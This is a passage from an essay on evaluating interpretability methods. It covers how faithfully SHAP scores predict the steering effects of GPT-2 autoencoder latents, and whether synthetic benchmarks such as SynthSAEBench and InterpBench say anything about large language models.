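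### Attribution scores for autoencoder features

Attribution methods can score latents in the same way as pixels or words. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such scores predict the effect of changing a latent. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on the 32,768 latents of an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to predict whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP to score how much each latent contributed to the classifiers' predictions.

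Each latent's effect is the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word when steering increases that latent alone. The table shows how well the average scores of 116 latents predicted the size and direction of these effects. Asterisks mark correlations that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Score | Correlation with size | Correlation with direction |
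|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural classifier | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41* |

SHAP only weakly indicated which latents mattered and did not reliably indicate the direction of their effects. For the neural classifier, SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input agreed much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they are faithful.

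These results are stronger evidence against using SHAP scores to choose which latents to steer than against SHAP itself. SHAP explained the classifiers, but the experimenters measured the effects of steering on GPT-2. A classifier can rely on a latent that GPT-2 ignores, and then even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier would predict the steering results badly.

The average SHAP scores may also have failed to predict direction because of the averaging itself. For the linear classifier, a latent's average score is its weight times the difference between its average value in the reviews being explained and its average value in a background sample. Both samples come from the same collection, so chance can decide the sign. If a latent has a weight of 2 and averages 0.50 in the explained reviews and 0.52 in the background sample, its score is −0.04, even though increasing it always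 makes the classifier's answer more positive. Scores for individual reviews predicted direction better than the averages did, but the correlations were only about 0.1.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also used sentences to which they had added an emotional phrase or from which they had deleted an emotional word, so they knew what had caused the change. SHAP ranked a latent that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time when they added a phrase, but only 52% of the time, about chance, when they deleted a word. Attribution maps of watermarked photographs also usually marked a watermark's presence better than its absence. An auditor could easily miss a behaviour that depends on something being left out.

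### Whether these cases resemble large models

Lindner and colleagues treat tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar", and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their synthetic features similarly. Autoencoders assume that features are directions, and the features in SynthSAEBench are directions by design. If an autoencoder fails on this benchmark, that assumption is not the cause, so the failure is good evidence of a problem with the autoencoder or its training.

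A circuit finder's success on networks with known circuits is much harder to generalize to language models. InterpBench's networks have weights distributed like those of ordinary trained networks, and they are closer than Tracr's to ordinary networks in how ACDC behaves on them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses InterpBench's kind of training to turn compiled programs into more realistic transformers. But a language model performs a vast number of tasks with the same components, while each InterpBench network performs one small task, so a circuit finder can succeed on it without having to separate one task from another.

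SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs' good probing results despite their poor reconstructions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has, how often they appear together or how much they overlap, so they had to guess these settings. Real networks may also contain kinds of structure that nobody has thought to simulate.

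TopK recovered features far better than the other designs on synthetic data, but on real activations its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage comes from the simplified setting and does not transfer. They may be right, but their evidence relies on the same measures they had just shown to be poor at detecting recovery, so TopK could be finding many more true features in Gemma without the scores showing it.

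Even a correctly recovered direction may not have a fixed meaning. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of training data in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that responds to "doctor" and one that responds to "male" would behave identically on that data, and researchers could distinguish them only by testing new cases. The paper also cites a feature for refusing harmful requests that researchers had identified from chat conversations but that failed to generalize to ordinary web text in the same model. A benchmark that draws its test cases from the same source as its training data would not expose either problem.
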